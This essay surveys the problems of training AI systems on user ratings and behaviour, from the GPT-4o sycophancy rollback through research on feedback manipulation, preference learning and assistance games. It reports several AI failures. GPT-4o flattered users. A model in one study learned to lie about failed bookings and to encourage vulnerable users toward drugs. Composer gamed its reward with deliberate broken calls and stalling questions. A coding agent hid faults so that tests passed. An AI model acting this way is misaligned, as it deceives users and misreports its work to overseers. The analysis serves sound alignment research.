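In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse.

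OpenAI's checks before the release missed the model's sycophancy. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call."

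An A/B test of this kind is poorly suited to catching a problem caused by user ratings. OpenAI judges these tests by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people rate flattering answers highly, a model that has learned to flatter them will also do well in a test based on their ratings. The testers could notice the problem because they judged the model by a different standard.

OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes in the same update, which included changes to how the model used its memory of past chats. The company says only that each may have contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

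### When a model learns whom to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effect of ratings in isolation. They used one language model to play the users and trained another, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the ratings those users gave. In each round, the second model learned to produce more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated.

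In one setting, users asked an AI assistant for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

In another setting, users described a temptation such as taking drugs. Some of them, called gameable users, gave good ratings to answers that encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. It identified them from hints in their background information, such as being easily convinced. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

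Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. They mixed in conventional safety training data, which improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the data. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and in the booking task it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings. But the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

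The researchers designed the simulated users so that harmful answers would earn better ratings. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. Annotators are harder to exploit in this way, since a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but can't adapt them to one person's weaknesses.

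Some evidence comes from real users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really their own, or acting against their values. The most common type of severe case, which involved false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

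The researchers then analyzed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values on the assistant's advice, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then saying "it wasn't me."

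This suggests that ratings can reveal a harm people have noticed, but may reward one they haven't. The contrast comes partly from the method, because the system often identified harmful actions by looking for expressions of regret. People also chose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model, which scores answers to guide training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over a user's judgment and generated up to 32 answers to each. Picking the highest-scoring answer hardly changed how often the chosen answer took over the user's judgment. The preference model therefore lacked the bias found in users' ratings, but it didn't correct the problem either.

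### Training on what users do

Some developers now train models directly on users' behavior. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trains its code-completion model on whether users accept its suggestions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company extended this approach to Composer, an agent that edits code. The company converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it, and can release a new version about every five hours. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

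Whether programmers keep an edit is better evidence of preference than whether someone keeps chatting, because programmers have to keep working with the code and can easily remove the edit. They may still keep an edit because nobody has noticed the security hole in it.

Composer also learned to get better rewards without doing better work. At first, the company left failed tool calls (commands such as reading a file) out of the training data. The model learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which spared it a bad reward. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

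They argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users, and that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. The first point is reasonable when users can see that the work isn't getting done. The second assumes that the reward captures what users want, which the developer needs to find out.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, but the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because it takes returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a better measure than minutes, since in Kleinberg and colleagues' model the reflective self decides whether to visit. But the *League of Legends* players who felt guilt or pressure also kept coming back.

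Return visits may be an even worse guide to people's preferences when they use a chatbot for company. *Engagement-Optimized Care*, a study of 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, describes a gap between the care they wanted and commercial systems designed for engagement. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of social chatbots over time. Those who used the chatbot more intensively at the start were more likely to keep using it, and sustained use predicted lower well-being. Loneliness might explain part of this, since lonely people may both use companions more and feel worse. A developer that rewarded a chatbot for return visits would still count these users as successes.

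### Adding more signals

An obvious remedy is to combine behavioral data with ratings, surveys and annotators' judgments. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method that counts passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with and predicts what people say they want. Another method uses the timing of return visits to estimate whether recommendations serve people's more reflective preferences.

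Combining signals helps only if the developer gives them suitable weights. For example, if an honest answer gets 3 from the primary signal and 1 from users' ratings, while a flattering answer gets 2 and 4, equal weights favor the flattering answer, 6 to 4.

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The two signals have the same values in every row, but a small change in their weights reverses the result. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes this kind of problem, in which a new signal weakened the influence of an old one.

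Long-term surveys could help set the weights on immediate signals. A developer could ask a random sample of users a month later whether an answer had helped them, and then check which signals predicted their replies. The sample would need to include people who had stopped using the product. The survey would identify messages that people regretted sending, but it might miss false beliefs they got from an answer, because people who still hold those beliefs will probably still be grateful for the answer.

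### Annotators who want different things

Collecting more signals doesn't resolve disagreement between people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, their mood or the instructions they received.

In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of the users who give feedback are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program that helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose leaving it out is worth 1 to each of the 80% with high incomes, while including it is worth 10 to each of the other 20%. Including it is better on average, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But comparisons record which answer each person prefers and not how much it matters to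 them, so 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, and the reward model learns to do so.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. They assume unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

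This can produce surprising results, for example when 60 of 100 annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most annotators like A best, but the reward model gives B the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. Without C in the data, A would have won. This way of scoring also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60 annotators who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

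The proposed fix is to learn a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data affects people's choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data that mixed comparisons where annotators chose the more helpful answer with comparisons where they chose the answer that better avoided assisting with harmful requests. The method detected the conflict between these goals without explicit information about it. Penalizing answers with a wide range of scores also made the preference model much less likely to favor answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

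This is useful for finding disagreement, but the developer still has to decide what to do about it. A cautious rule against disputed answers would also prevent the system from mentioning the Pell Grant. A wide range also doesn't show why people's choices vary. Half of the annotators may love an answer that the other half hate, or all of them may be guessing.

### Scoring decisions instead of results

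The regret-based model by Knox and colleagues deals with a different problem. It scores clips of behavior by how good the decisions are rather than by the reward in each clip.

Suppose an annotator compares two clips of a coding agent. In the first, the agent removes a faulty module, temporarily breaking five tests on the way to a proper fix. In the second, it hides the fault, and every test passes. A learner built on the assumption that people add up the tests passed would predict that the annotator will choose the second clip. If the annotator chooses the first, that learner may learn to reward breaking tests. A regret-based learner can account for the choice because it considers the value of the agent's position at the end of each clip, which is higher after the first.

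Knox and colleagues found that the regret model also led to better reward functions. It seems worth using for agents that work in many steps, though they left tests with deep learning to future work. But it assumes that annotators can recognize a good decision. Someone who doesn't understand the code an agent writes may prefer the clip in which every test passes, and the reward function inferred from that choice would then be wrong. Knox and colleagues also suggest designing the task so that people's choices fit the model better, which could reduce such errors but would also influence the choices.

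### Assistants that stay uncertain about the goal

All of these repairs produce a reward that the system then treats as settled. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share one reward function, but only the person knows it, so the assistant has to help while still working out the goal.

Uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to ask. Suppose it is 60% sure that Maya wants the cheaper of two flights. Booking the right one is worth 10 and booking the wrong one is worth −10, so acting on its best guess is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If asking takes time worth 1 and Maya answers truthfully, asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Composer also learned to ask questions, but it did so because asking protected its reward. In an assistance game, a question is rewarded only if it helps with the person's goal.

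Until recently, researchers had solved such games only in very simple settings. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, created one in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of *Minecraft*. The house has to fit inside a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which still allows more than 10^400 possible goals. Only the person can see the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

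The assistant uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next moves, then searches ahead for actions that would help. The researchers compared it with an assistant trained only to imitate a human helper. In the main study, 16 people built the same house alone and with each of three helpers, in random order and without knowing which helper was which.

| Helper | Helpfulness (1–5) | 90% interval |
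|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained assistant | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

People needed significantly fewer actions to build with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For instance, if it built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

The assistant still needed a model of how people behave, and the choice of model mattered a great deal. One roughly Boltzmann-rational model finished 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people, and predicted their moves very poorly. Assistants trained with this model, or with another that pursued reward efficiently, did worst when paired with other models of people. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real players, based on just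 18 recorded building sessions. An assistant that is uncertain about the goal can therefore still be wrong about how people pursue it.

This is the most promising of the repairs, because the assistant can learn from corrections as it works. But the experiment's goal was unusually clear. Participants had a fixed blueprint, and the researchers knew how to score every block. Someone who asks for help with a difficult letter to their sister may not know what they want it to say until they have read a few drafts, and the drafts may change their mind. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their assistant with one trained fully on human comparisons, because it is hard to judge a single step to the left or right. For chatbots, they propose assistance games in which language models play the users and score the results, which would again raise the question of how realistic simulated users are.

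### Whether preferences are the right target

The repairs all aim to learn preferences more accurately. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that this is the wrong goal. Preferences leave out the reasons behind them, and a single score can't represent values that people are unable to trade off against each other, such as loyalty to a friend and honesty. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, just as a good doctor doesn't prescribe whatever the patient would rate most highly. It also proposes that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

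*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels, from what they want in the next five minutes to what they want over the next decade, and form some of them while using AI systems. A system that aims only to satisfy expressed preferences could succeed by changing what people want, as in the last section's example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

The GPT-4o update gives this view some support. The testers' doubts were a better guide than users' approval. OpenAI already had a written standard that discouraged sycophancy, but that wasn't enough because the company had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the ratings.

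One good reply from defenders of preference learning is that Kleinberg and colleagues already distinguish what people choose on impulse from what they want on reflection, so the answer may be to find better evidence of reflective preferences. This reply works for the chips example but is less convincing when a system can influence how people reflect.

Another reply is that negotiating a standard also requires learning what people want. Someone has to decide who takes part and how to settle disagreements, and the participants can misreport their views just as annotators can. A developer could also invoke standards to overrule users who know their own lives better than the developer does. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* can answer that an open negotiation at least lets people argue about reasons, whereas training a reward model resolves their disagreements without anyone being told.

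Even a well-chosen standard leaves much undecided. For example, it might require a travel assistant to be honest about the risk of a missed connection, but the assistant still has to learn whether a particular traveler would rather take that risk.
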